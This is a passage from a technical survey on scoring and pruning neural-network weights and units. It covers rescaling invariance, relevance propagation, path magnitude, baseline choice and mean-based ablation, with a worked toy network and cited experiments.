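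These scales were chosen to produce a reversal, but less targeted ones also had large effects. In 66 tests on layers of four kinds of language model, with fixed scales from 0.125 to 10, the top three heads before and after rescaling typically shared one head. Two random sets of three from 12 heads would share 0.75 heads on average.

Scales in ordinary trained networks are much less extreme. In eight public models, Kim found that balancing the norms of the paired weights would require rescaling them by factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, which is consistent with the tendency of training to keep norms balanced. Retraining DistilBERT for three passes over the data hardly changed the balance. The theorem therefore does not imply that gradient rankings are arbitrary in practice for a model that has not been rescaled. However, some tools rescale a network to make it easier to store with fewer bits,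 and an engineer who prunes it afterwards will use gradients from the rescaled version.

Small changes in a ranking can also have a large effect on accuracy. In one test on ELECTRA, another language model, Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest raw gradients from the original network and from a rescaled copy. The two sets differed by only four heads. Accuracy fell from 95.18% to 50.92%, close to chance, for the original network, but only to 94.84% for the rescaled copy. Here the original weights gave the worse ranking. Even scales between 0.5 and 2 led to a gap of 17.89 percentage points on paraphrase recognition, though less than one point on film reviews.

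Kim tested three remedies: measuring each head's effect by removing it, balancing the paired weights before taking gradients, and multiplying the norm of each block of weights by the norm of its gradient. All three gave the same top heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. But Kim notes that pruning after balancing can still harm accuracy.

Weight times gradient is unchanged by rescaling hidden coordinates, but not by mixing them. Two successive linear maps with weight matrices A and B compute the product BA. For any invertible matrix G, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves this product the same. If G is diagonal with positive entries, it only rescales the coordinates between the two maps, and the proof above applies. Otherwise, G can turn each coordinate into a mixture of the old ones, so a score for "coordinate 1" then applies to a combination of the original coordinates.

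Such mixing is possible in LoRA adapters, pairs of small matrices that engineers add to a model to fine-tune it. Kim proves that, depending on G, deleting one coordinate can change the product of the matrices by an arbitrarily large amount, even though G does not affect the product before deletion. Another score in Kim's paper does not change under any such mixing, but it measures the importance of the whole product and so cannot rank individual coordinates.

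### Pruning by relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units that produced it. It starts with the value of the output and passes it backward one layer at a time. If unit i has activation aᵢ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ to the sum zⱼ in unit j of the next layer, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Unit i then receives the same fraction of unit j's relevance Rⱼ:

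Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Without biases, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. At the test point, the example network's output of 1.68 divides into 0.18 for unit 1 and 1.5 for unit 2.

These numbers equal activation times gradient, as the basic rule's scores always do in a ReLU network. If Rⱼ is written as aⱼ·mⱼ, the zⱼ cancels because aⱼ equals zⱼ for an active ReLU unit, which leaves Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·mⱼ. The sum is the usual backpropagation formula for gradients. The basic rule is therefore also invariant to hidden-unit rescaling.

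Researchers often modify the rule to reduce noise. One variant counts only positive contributions, and another, LRP-ε, adds a small constant ε to the denominator's absolute value to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. A fixed ε breaks exact invariance, as λ did in the score of Ko and colleagues. With ε = 0.01, the relevance that passes through unit 2 to its input is 1.47 in version A, where the unit's sum is 0.5, but 1.07 in version B, where the sum is 0.025. The effect is negligible if ε is far smaller than any sum that matters.

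Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, used relevance to prune image classifiers without retraining them. They divided each network into four groups of layers and searched for the combination of LRP rules that gave the highest average accuracy across 20 pruning levels. They scored each part of the network by its average relevance over ten images from each of three classes, then tested how well the pruned network could tell those classes apart. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

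The table gives the largest percentage of parts each method could remove while the network kept 95% of its original accuracy. The margin of error is about 3 points. Earlier researchers tuned the "faithful" rules to explain predictions, and the rules of Yeom and colleagues come from an earlier pruning method. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the input.

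| Parts removed | LRP tuned for pruning | "Faithful" LRP | LRP rules of Yeom and colleagues | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45 | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 57 | 51 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66 | 51 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

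The choice of rule matters. For the transformer's attention heads, random pruning did about as well as the rules of Yeom and colleagues and better than integrated gradients. Rules that explain predictions well in terms of the input were not always the best for pruning. Applying LRP-ε throughout the transformer, without a search, allowed 64% of the heads to be removed, almost as many as the tuned rules allowed.

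The comparison favours the tuned rules because only these rules were optimised for the accuracy of pruned networks. Hatefi and colleagues also left out magnitude pruning because Yeom and colleagues had already found it much worse. The high pruning rates also depend on the easy three-class task. With all 1,000 classes, ResNet-18 and a version of VGG-16 tolerated the loss of only a few percent of their filters.

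A part has negative relevance when it lowers the score of the predicted class. Hatefi and colleagues got the best results by keeping the sign during the calculation and then removing the parts with relevance closest to zero first. Removing a part with strongly negative relevance changes the output as much as removing one with equally strong positive relevance.

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to single weights in Llama and OPT language models. The procedure resembles Wanda, but uses relevance instead of the product of weight and input norm. Scoring on general text identifies weights to remove for compression, and scoring on examples of one task identifies a circuit for that task. The paper also compared scores on toxic and ordinary text to find weights whose removal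 would reduce toxic outputs without damaging the rest of the model. The rankings are meant to differ between the three applications, because each uses different data.

### What local estimates miss

A gradient describes the network as it is, with every part in place. It can be zero for a part that matters if the output has levelled off. Take a network that computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

where h1 and h2 are the activations of two earlier units, both equal to 1. The output is 1, and because the ReLU is switched off, small changes in h1 or h2 have no effect. First-order and second-order scores are therefore zero for both units. Removing either one really does leave the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Integrated gradients, with zero as the baseline, gives each unit a score of 0.5, because its path includes the region where the output still responds.

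A comparison of methods in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) suggests that this difference can matter in language models, depending on the task. Each method ranked attention heads and feedforward layers, and was scored on how much of the model's performance the top-ranked parts preserved (higher is better). On four tests of subject-verb agreement, input times gradient scored between 1.10 and 1.26, about the same as integrated gradients. On four arithmetic tasks it scored only 0.14, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20 and a version of LRP for transformers scored between 0.72 and 1.19.

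Relevance rules can also reduce the dependence on local gradients. Attribution patching, a common tool for finding circuits, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a part's activation with its value on a different input. *RelP* uses LRP coefficients instead, because gradients become noisy in deep and strongly nonlinear networks.

Interactions also make scores unreliable when parts are removed together. Deleting either weight of unit 2 in the example network raises the loss by 1.5. Deleting both also raises it by 1.5, since the unit already contributes nothing after the first deletion. Adding the two Optimal Brain Damage scores gives 3, twice the true value. Including the off-diagonal term of the Hessian worsens the estimate to 6, because the expansion is accurate only for small changes and deleting both weights removes the whole unit.

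Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found a related problem in a circuit for working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. When attribution patching pruned heavily, it removed heads that matter because of how they interact with other heads. Gu and colleagues therefore used it only to narrow down the candidate connections, then chose among those that remained with a slower method that learns which ones to keep. The combination was 46% faster than their baseline methods and just as faithful to the original model.

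Measuring the effect of removing each part of a network avoids the Taylor approximation, but it takes at least one extra run of the network per part. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each attention head by the increase in loss when that head alone is switched off. It then combines the head scores with the magnitudes of individual weights, so which weights are pruned can still depend on their scale.

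Even measured effects can be misleading if the quantity measured has levelled off. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored heads in models that write out their reasoning before answering school mathematics problems. The reasoning usually stated the answer already, so the models could copy it and the loss on the final answer was almost zero. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, pruning by scores based on this loss gave accuracies 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than pruning by the loss on the reasoning. Results for two larger models were inconclusive.

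Mishra also measured the effects of single neurons in one of the smaller models. Rankings from two halves of the data correlated at 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100. In 90% of the groups, removing all 100 neurons together raised the loss, although the sum of their separate effects was negative. Mishra concludes that the individual effects cancel out. But most of these effects were smaller than the rounding error in the calculation, so part of the gap between the group effects and the sums may be accumulated rounding error.

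Accuracy also fell abruptly as Mishra removed more heads. It stayed close to the original at first, then dropped to half after Mishra had removed only 12% to 15% of the heads, even with scores based on the reasoning. When Mishra removed the same number of heads ranked by weight magnitude, almost no answers were correct in any of the four models.

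## Scoring a weight by all the paths that use it

In deeper networks, Lookahead scores still depend on the scales of some hidden units. Scoring a weight by every chain of connections that uses it, from the inputs to the output, removes this dependence. Gonon and colleagues use these chains to define path magnitude, a score that needs no data and stays the same however the hidden units are rescaled.

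### Writing a network as a list of paths

A path starts at an input, follows connections through the hidden units and ends at an output. Its coordinate is the product of the weights along it. Each bias also starts a path at its unit, with a coordinate equal to the bias times the weights from there to the output. The path-lifting is the list of all these coordinates. For a single unit that computes u·ReLU(v·x + w), the list has two entries, u·v and u·w.

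The products leave out the effect of the ReLUs, which can switch paths on and off. For a given input, a path is active if every ReLU unit on it is on. The output is then

y = Σₚ aₚ · xₚ · φₚ

where φₚ is the product for path p, xₚ is the value of the input where the path starts (1 for a bias path), and aₚ is 1 if the path is active and 0 if it is not. Version A of the example network has two paths, with products 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 1 × 3 = 3. Both are active for all positive inputs, which gives 0.2·x1 + 3·x2.

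Hidden-unit rescaling leaves every path product unchanged. Take a path with weights a, b and c that passes through units j and k, whose factors are λⱼ and λₖ. After rescaling, the product is

(λⱼ·a) · (λₖ·b/λⱼ) · (c/λₖ) = a·b·c

Every factor cancels because a path that enters a hidden unit also leaves it. The factors also cancel on a bias path because rescaling multiplies the bias by its unit's factor. All the factors are positive, so rescaling doesn't change which units are active.

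Rouchouse and colleagues note that the path products and the signs of the weights together determine the network's function. The signs are necessary because two units with the same path product can compute different functions. A unit with weights 1 and 1 computes ReLU(x), which is zero for negative inputs. A unit with weights −1 and −1 also has a path product of 1, but it computes −ReLU(−x), which is zero for positive inputs.

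### From paths to a score for each weight

The path norm of a network is the sum of the absolute values of all its path products. The path magnitude of a weight is the part of that sum that comes from paths containing the weight:

path magnitude of w = Σ |φₚ|, over all paths p that contain w

Deleting the weight lowers the path norm by exactly this amount.

There are too many paths to compute this by listing them. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) puts their number at about 10⁵³ for ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. But a single run of the network gives the path norm if we replace every weight and bias with its absolute value and set every input to 1, because each unit then adds up the absolute path products that reach it. Max-pooling units, which normally pass on only the largest of their inputs, must add them up instead. *A path-norm toolkit for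 modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) shows that the shortcut fails without this change.

Automatic differentiation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, then gives the scores of all the weights at once. Let N be the path norm. For a path that contains w, |φₚ| is |w| times a number that does not depend on w, so multiplying its derivative with respect to w by w gives |φₚ| again. The derivative is zero for every other path. Therefore

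w · ∂N/∂w = Σ |φₚ|, over all paths p that contain w

This score is the weight times the gradient of the path norm, instead of the gradient of the loss. On a graphics processor, Gonon and colleagues scored the 12 million weights of ResNet-18 in 32 milliseconds. Scoring by magnitude took 3.2 milliseconds, and estimating the Optimal Brain Damage scores took 51 to 155 milliseconds, depending on the number of images used.

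Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) had already introduced this score in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, as part of SynFlow, a method for pruning networks before training. They also proved a conservation law: for any hidden unit, the scores of the incoming weights and the bias add up to the same total as the scores of the outgoing weights. This holds because every path that reaches a hidden unit, or starts there, must leave it. Researchers can therefore rank units by this total and calculate it from either side. The magnitudes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights need not match. In version B, for example, unit 2 has an incoming weight of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 60.

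Because of the conservation law, the scores in every layer of a layered network without biases add up to the same total, so weights in a large layer have lower scores on average. Heavy pruning in a single cut can then delete an entire layer, which disconnects the network. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this by pruning in 100 rounds and recomputing the scores after each one. As a layer loses weights, the remaining ones receive a larger share of its total. In tests on 12 combinations of network and dataset, SynFlow consistently gave the highest accuracy when fewer than about 3% of the weights remained. The recomputed scores are still invariant to rescaling, because rescaling doesn't change a pruned network's path products either.

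A small change to the formula can destroy the invariance, however. Gebhart, Saxena and Schrater (2021), in *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization*, tried a variant that scores a weight by summing the squared products of its paths and dividing by the weight itself. Rescaling changes the divisor but not the sum. In version A, the two highest scores are 9 and 3, both in unit 2. In version B, they are 180 for unit 2's incoming weight and 0.4 for unit 1's outgoing weight. Keeping only those two weights disconnects the network. Multiplying the score by the weight would restore the invariance.

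### A limit on how much the output can change

Path magnitude comes with a guarantee. For any input x, Gonon and colleagues prove that

change in output ≤ max(1, largest |xᵢ|) × (sum of the path magnitudes of the deleted weights)

If the network has several outputs, the left side is the sum of their absolute changes. The theorem covers ReLU networks with biases, pooling and skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers. It requires that no weight changes sign, and pruning meets this condition because it only sets weights to zero. The formula above bounds the effect of deleting weights, but not the effect of adjusting the remaining weights afterwards.

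Each path contributes at most |xₚ|·|φₚ| to the output, so the proof would be easy if deleting a weight affected only the paths through it. But a deletion can also switch later units on or off, which changes the contribution of other paths. Gonon and colleagues therefore move the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones, changing each path product in only one direction. Units switch a finite number of times along the way. Between switches the easy argument applies, and at a switch the output does not jump because ReLU is continuous, so adding up the bounds for the intervals between switches gives the full bound.

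The bound can be exact for the example network. In version A, where no input exceeds 1, it limits the change in output from deleting either of unit 1's weights to 0.2, and the output does change by 0.2 at x1 = 1. The limit is the same in version B. An earlier bound, which depends on the largest change in any single weight, limits the change from deleting unit 1's outgoing weight to 7.4 in version A and 144 in version B.

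For a large network, the guarantee is likely to be too loose to use. In the toolkit paper, Gonon and colleagues calculated a path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a standard trained ResNet-18, and the norms of four deeper networks were too large to store as 32-bit numbers. Even if the deleted weights account for a tiny fraction of such a total, the guarantee could still allow a change far larger than any real output. The path norm is so large because it counts every path as active at once and ignores the signs of the products. Path magnitude may still rank the weights of such a network usefully, but experiments have to show whether it does.

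### Rescaling a ResNet on purpose

Gonon and colleagues tested the ranking on ResNet-18 and ImageNet, in five steps:

1. Train the full network for 90 passes over 99% of the training images, and use the remaining 1% to choose the best version.
2. In some runs, rescale the trained network. ResNet-18 consists of blocks with two convolutional layers each. For each channel between the two layers, draw a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 at random, multiply the channel's incoming weights by it and divide the outgoing weights by it. Adjust the normalisation step between the layers so that the function stays the same.
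3. Delete the lowest-scoring weights in a single cut, ranking all the convolutional layers and the final layer together.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to the values they had after the first five passes of training.
5. Retrain for the remaining 85 passes, with the deleted weights fixed at zero.

Rewinding discards the rescaled values, so the rescaling can affect the final accuracy only by changing which weights survive. The full network had an accuracy of 67.7% on the test images. The pruned networks had these accuracies, in per cent:

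| Weights removed | Magnitude | Magnitude after rescaling | Path magnitude, with or without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| 60% | 68.2 | 57.5 | 67.9 |
| 80% | 66.5 | 15.8 | 66.0 |

The choice of score hardly matters when 10% or 20% of the weights are removed. When 80% are removed, rescaling reduces the accuracy of magnitude pruning from 66.5% to 15.8%, and 85 passes of retraining do not recover the lost accuracy. Path magnitude selects the same weights with or without rescaling and reaches 66.0%.

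Layer sizes probably explain why the damage appears between 20% and 40%. About two thirds of the rescaled channels have their outgoing weights divided by 128 or 4,096. If every block is rescaled, these weights make up roughly 36% of all the weights in ResNet-18, and magnitude pruning deletes them first. By the time 40% of the weights are gone, most of these channels have no outgoing weights left, like unit 2 in version B after the smallest weight is deleted.

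Without rescaling, path magnitude is 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points worse than plain magnitude at every level. Gonon and colleagues used training settings that others had chosen for magnitude pruning, and they give no margins of error, so the difference may not be meaningful. But the experiment provides no evidence that path magnitude improves on plain magnitude in an ordinary trained network. The factors of 128 and 4,096 are also far more extreme than the imbalances Kim found in public language models. The argument for path magnitude is that its ranking cannot depend on the scales of the hidden units.

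### Path scores for the four versions

Path magnitude gives these scores for the example network:

| Version | Unit 1: incoming weight, outgoing weight | Unit 2: incoming weight, outgoing weight | Unit kept when two weights remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2 | 3, 3 | Unit 2 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2 | 3, 3 | Unit 2 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.003, 0.003 | Unit 1 |
| D | 0.2, 2.2 | 3, 3 | Unit 2 |

Versions A and B get identical scores, and pruning to two weights keeps both weights of the more important unit. Pruning to two weights by magnitude alone disconnects the network.

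In version C the ranking reverses. The path through unit 2 now has the product 0.001 × 3 = 0.003, because the compensating factor of 1,000 is in the data, which path magnitude doesn't use. Setting every input to 1 compares the effect of x1 = 1 with the effect of a length of one millimetre. The error bound still holds, since the inputs now reach 1,000 and 0.003 × 1,000 = 3. But it multiplies both units' scores by 1,000, so the bound for unit 1 is 200, although the true maximum change is 0.2.

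One remedy is to weight each path by the input where it starts, which Gebhart and colleagues did by replacing the ones with each input's average value. In version C this gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for unit 1 and 0.003 × 500 = 1.5 for unit 2, which is the right order. In their experiments, which pruned networks before training, the weighted scores generally led to lower accuracy than the unweighted ones, though they did better under light pruning. The method also fails on standardised inputs, because their average is zero and every path from an input would score zero.

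Standardising the inputs and leaving the scores unweighted works better here. All four versions then score the incoming weights of units 1 and 2 at 0.058 and 0.87, and their outgoing weights at 0.16 and 2.37. The outgoing scores are higher because standardising adds a bias to each unit. In both layers, unit 2 scores 15 times as high as unit 1, which matches the ratio of their effects on the output.

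Version D has a new path that starts at unit 1's bias of 20. The product along this path is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the outgoing weight's score rises from 0.2 to 2.2. The incoming weight still scores 0.2 and the bias scores 2, so their sum equals the outgoing weight's score, as the conservation law requires. Unit 2 still ranks first only because the shift is small. If the network received x1 − 20 and unit 1 had a bias of 40, unit 1's outgoing weight would score 4.2 and rank above both of unit 2's weights.

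The increase does not reflect a larger contribution from unit 1. In version D, the path from the input contributes between −2 and −1.8 to the output and the bias path contributes 2, so their sum is still between 0 and 0.2. Path magnitude adds the absolute values of the two products, so the cancellation does not lower the score.

### Cancelling paths, inactive paths and attention

Paths through different units can cancel in the same way. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x1) and have outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Each of their weights scores 5, although deleting both units would leave the function unchanged.

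The score also counts paths that are never active. The third unit from the first section, ReLU(x1 − 5), is off for all inputs between 0 and 1. If its outgoing weight is 1,000, that weight ranks first in the network with a score of 6,000, the sum of the absolute values of its path product (1,000) and its bias path (−5,000). If the outgoing weight is 0, the unit ranks last. So path magnitude, though invariant to rescaling, can change even when the function on the data does not. Weight times gradient gives the unit a score of zero in both cases.

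The theory does not cover attention, which excludes most language models. An attention head multiplies activations by other activations, so its output is not a sum of fixed weight products that switch on and off. Lebeurrier and colleagues list transformers as future work and point out that many use smooth alternatives to ReLU, for which rescaling hidden units preserves the function only approximately.

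Transformers also have rescalings that leave their output exactly unchanged. Besides the one between queries and keys, Kim describes one between a head's value and output matrices, and another inside the feedforward layers of Llama-style models. A score for attention heads has to be invariant to these rescalings, and the path products of a ReLU network do not provide such a score.

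## Choosing what replaces a removed part

Removing a part of a network means putting something else in its place, usually zero. Setting a weight to zero has the same effect on the next unit as keeping the weight and feeding zero through that one connection. The weight's score therefore depends on what an input of zero represents.

In version A of the example network, x1 = 0 is the lower end of the data. In version D, where the input is x1 − 10, an input of zero means x1 = 10, ten times the largest value in the data. Zeroing unit 1's incoming weight therefore changes the output at the test point by 1.82 in version D, compared with 0.18 in version A. In version D, the weight outranks those of unit 2, whose removal changes the output by 1.5, although both versions compute the same function. The ranking also changes when the effect is averaged over the data. The mean squared change for unit 1's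 incoming weight is 0.013 in version A and 3.61 in version D, compared with 3 for unit 2.

This problem also arises outside pruning. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods that explain a model's predictions by simulating the removal of inputs, and lists how a method removes inputs as one of the three choices that define it.

### The shift test

The idea of testing a score by shifting the input comes from research on saliency methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance for a prediction and draw the scores as a heat map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built pairs of networks that differ only in the origin of their inputs. If a constant m is added to the input, a first-layer unit with weights w can compensate through its bias b:

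w·x + b = w·(x + m) + (b − w·m)

Both networks have the same weights, activations from the first hidden layer onward, and gradients with respect to the input. Version D is this construction with m = −10.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its counterpart received values between −1 and 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Raw gradients gave identical heat maps for the two networks, and so did two related methods, Guided Backprop and PatternNet. The results for methods that divide the output among the pixels were mixed:

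| Method | All pixels shifted by −1 | Checkered image added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Maps differ | Maps differ |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Maps differ | Maps differ |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Maps differ |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Maps differ | Maps differ |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

The black baseline is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. When every pixel shifts by −1, that value also shifts by −1, so the difference between image and baseline stays the same. If a checkered image is added to every input instead, the baseline is still uniform, so the difference contains the checkerboard and the heat map shows it. PatternAttribution calculates its reference point from the covariance between the inputs and a unit's output, which adding the same image to every input does not change.

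Kindermans and colleagues could produce almost any explanation by choosing a suitable shift. To make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat, they calculated the shift by dividing the desired map by the gradient and subtracting the original image. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. Every method in the table except PatternAttribution then produced the cat as its explanation for the digit's classification.

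Raw gradients pass this test only because the two networks have identical weights. They would fail under a change of input units, as they do in version C. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data first would undo a constant shift, but would not undo every transformation that leaves the predictions unchanged.

These experiments concern scores for inputs, but the argument also applies to weights, because deleting a weight w removes w·x from a unit's sum. If the deletion also adds w·r to the bias, for some reference value r, the sum changes by |w·(x − r)|. Shifting the origin does not change this amount as long as r shifts with x. Ordinary pruning fixes r at zero, so the amount depends on where the origin is.

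Setting r to the input's mean solves the problem in version D, as it does for Wanda. In version A the mean of x1 is 0.5, so deleting unit 1's incoming weight adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to a bias of zero. In version D the mean is −9.5, so the deletion adds 2 × (−9.5) = −19 to a bias of 20, which also gives a bias of 1 and the same pruned network.

### Which reference to use

Integrated gradients can pass the shift test if the baseline is converted along with the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved this for a family of methods that follow a path from a baseline to the input. Changing x to c·x + d multiplies the distance from the baseline by c and divides the gradient by c, while d cancels, so the attribution stays the same. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adopts this property as an axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires temperature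 to get the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the baseline conversion explicit. A baseline of 0 °C has to become 32 °F, and a black image has to become the checkered image after the checkered shift.

This explains the failures that Kindermans and colleagues found, but gives no reason to start from 0 °C. An attribution also needs a baseline if its scores are to add up to the output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that always returns the same nonzero number. No input affects the result, so every input should score zero, but the scores would have to add up to that number.

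*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) assigns a share of the output to the biases, so the scores add up to the output exactly. For unit 1 at the test point, however, the shares still depend on the origin: the input gets 0.18 and the bias 0 in version A, while the input gets −1.82 and the bias 2 in version D.

Most later work looks for a better baseline. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), many implementations use zero by default, but the path from zero to the input may start far from any training data, where nothing has constrained the model's gradients. The mean is usually closer to the data but may still be atypical of it. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines drawn from the data, so the result depends less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference in terms of the model's predicted probabilities instead of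 choosing a reference input.

In medicine, a natural replacement is sometimes a healthy version of the patient's data, with the disease removed. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that integrated gradients with a perfect healthy baseline assigns nonzero scores only to the features that the disease has altered. In its experiments, attributions gradually worsened as the baseline moved from the healthy version towards zeros. But someone has to generate the healthy version, and hidden units rarely have an obvious equivalent.

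The mean is easy to calculate for any input or unit. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses a linear model to show that a baseline of zeros can give counterintuitive scores because the meaning of zero is arbitrary. It also shows that with a mean baseline, the score for gender is the same however the data encode it. For a single prediction, however, a mean baseline gives a score of zero to any input that equals its average. This happens at the test point, where x2 = 0.5. Replacing unit 2 by its mean leaves the output there unchanged, while replacing unit 1 by its mean changes it by 0.08. A ranking based on the mean therefore has to average the effect over the data.

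### The cost of replacing a unit by its mean

Let a be the activation of a hidden unit and v the list of its outgoing weights. Replacing a by a constant c changes the sums in the next layer by (c − a)·v. The average squared size of this change is

‖v‖² · average of (c − a)² = ‖v‖² · [(c − mean of a)² + variance of a]

The constant appears only in the first term in the brackets, which is zero when c equals the mean. The lowest possible cost is therefore

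cost = variance of a × ‖v‖²

The unit can then be removed from the network. It would always send c·v to the next layer, so adding c·v to that layer's biases has the same effect. Pruning researchers call this folding the mean into the bias.

The example network gives these costs:

| Version | Unit 1: variance × squared outgoing weight | Unit 2: variance × squared outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 × 0.01 = 0.0033 | 0.083 × 9 = 0.75 |
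| B | 0.333 × 0.01 = 0.0033 | 0.00021 × 3,600 = 0.75 |
| C | 0.333 × 0.01 = 0.0033 | 0.083 × 9 = 0.75 |
| D | 0.333 × 0.01 = 0.0033 | 0.083 × 9 = 0.75 |

The ranking is correct in all four versions without any standardisation. Rescaling a unit by a factor s multiplies its variance by s² and divides the squared norm of its outgoing weights by s², so the score doesn't change, as Asiaee proves. Changing the inputs' units of measurement or origin doesn't change the activation, because the first layer compensates. The score is also zero for units that do nothing on the data. Path magnitude can rank the unit ReLU(x1 − 5) first, but this unit is always zero for inputs between 0 and 1, so replacing it with that constant adds no error.

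For the example network, the formula gives exactly the mean squared change in the output. This holds wherever the output is affine in the unit, meaning a multiple of the unit's activation plus terms that do not involve the unit. In a deeper network, the formula measures the change in the next layer's sums, and later layers may amplify or cancel that change.

As with Optimal Brain Damage, the errors from replacing several parts don't add up. If two copies of unit 2 each have an outgoing weight of 1.5, replacing one adds an error of 0.19 and replacing both adds 0.75, twice the sum of the separate errors. Replacing either of the two cancelling units from the previous section, with outgoing weights of 5 and −5, adds 2.08, but replacing both adds nothing. Asiaee measured such interactions in random groups of 32 units in the last hidden layer of a small image classifier. The entries of the curvature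 matrix that link different units had a combined norm 0.85 times that of the whole matrix, so treating the units as independent left out a large part of it.

Researchers use the same score for language models. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced FLAP, which prunes LLaMA models without retraining and adjusts the biases to compensate. *Everybody Prune Now* (2024) gives FLAP's score for a feed-forward unit as the sample variance of its activation times the squared norm of its outgoing weights, with a corresponding formula for attention heads.

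### Variance-Based Pruning

A simpler method ranks units by variance alone. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, proceed in three steps:

1. Run the trained network on data and record the mean and variance of each hidden unit in its feed-forward layers.
2. Remove the units with the lowest variance, ranking all the layers together.
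3. Fold the means of the removed units into the biases of the next layer.

The reason given for ranking by variance is that an activation's variance equals the expected squared error from replacing the activation with its mean. This measures the error in the activation, but the error in the next layer also depends on the outgoing weights, which the score leaves out.

In the example network, this omission alone gives the wrong answer. In version A, the variance is 0.333 for unit 1 and 0.083 for unit 2, so Variance-Based Pruning would remove unit 2. In version B, the variance of unit 2 is only 0.00021. Scaling up unit 2 in version A by any factor above 2 would instead rank it above unit 1, so the ranking depends on the scale of the hidden units. Asiaee's experiments on rescaled image classifiers confirm this failure.

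Asiaee also works out when variance alone would be justified. If the loss has gradient gₛ and curvature hₛ with respect to the unit's activation aₛ on example s, a second-order approximation gives the best constant as

c = (Σₛ hₛ·aₛ − Σₛ gₛ) / Σₛ hₛ

This equals the mean if every gradient is zero and the curvature is the same for every example. Ranking units by variance also requires all units to have the same curvature. Rescaling a unit by s divides its curvature by s², so even if the units have equal curvature under one set of weights, they don't under most equivalent sets.

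The method nevertheless works well on ordinary trained networks. Berisha and colleagues removed 20% of the feed-forward units from DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, and measured 80.9% accuracy on ImageNet without retraining, compared with 81.7% for the full network. After they removed 55%, accuracy was 57.6%, and ten passes of retraining raised it to 80.7%. Training may keep the outgoing weights similar enough for variance to be a reasonable guide. These networks also use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so rescaling hidden units does not produce exactly equivalent networks.

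Another experiment by Berisha and colleagues separates the choice of units from the choice of replacement. They removed half of DeiT-Base's feed-forward units and measured accuracy before and after retraining:

| Ranking by variance | Mean folded into bias | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 66.4% | 81.0% |
| Yes | No | 26.0% | 80.6% |
| No | Yes | 55.2% | 80.2% |

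Before retraining, leaving out the mean lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, while giving up the variance ranking lowered it by 11. Retraining removed nearly all of both differences, presumably because the network can learn the missing biases. The choice of replacement matters more to a researcher interpreting the original network, because retraining would change the network being studied.

Where the variance is measured also matters. Accuracy before retraining was 0.4% when the statistics came from before the nonlinearity. GELU maps negative values into a narrow range near zero, so a unit's input to GELU can vary widely while its output barely changes.

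### Zero, mean, resampled and optimised values

Interpretability researchers call the removal of a part ablation, and have tried several replacement values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the main ones. Zero ablation sets a part's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the data. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses the activation from a matched input that lacks the relevant information, such as the same sentence with different names. Optimal ablation, which the paper introduces, uses the constant that harms the model's performance least.

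In the example network, the average squared change in the output is:

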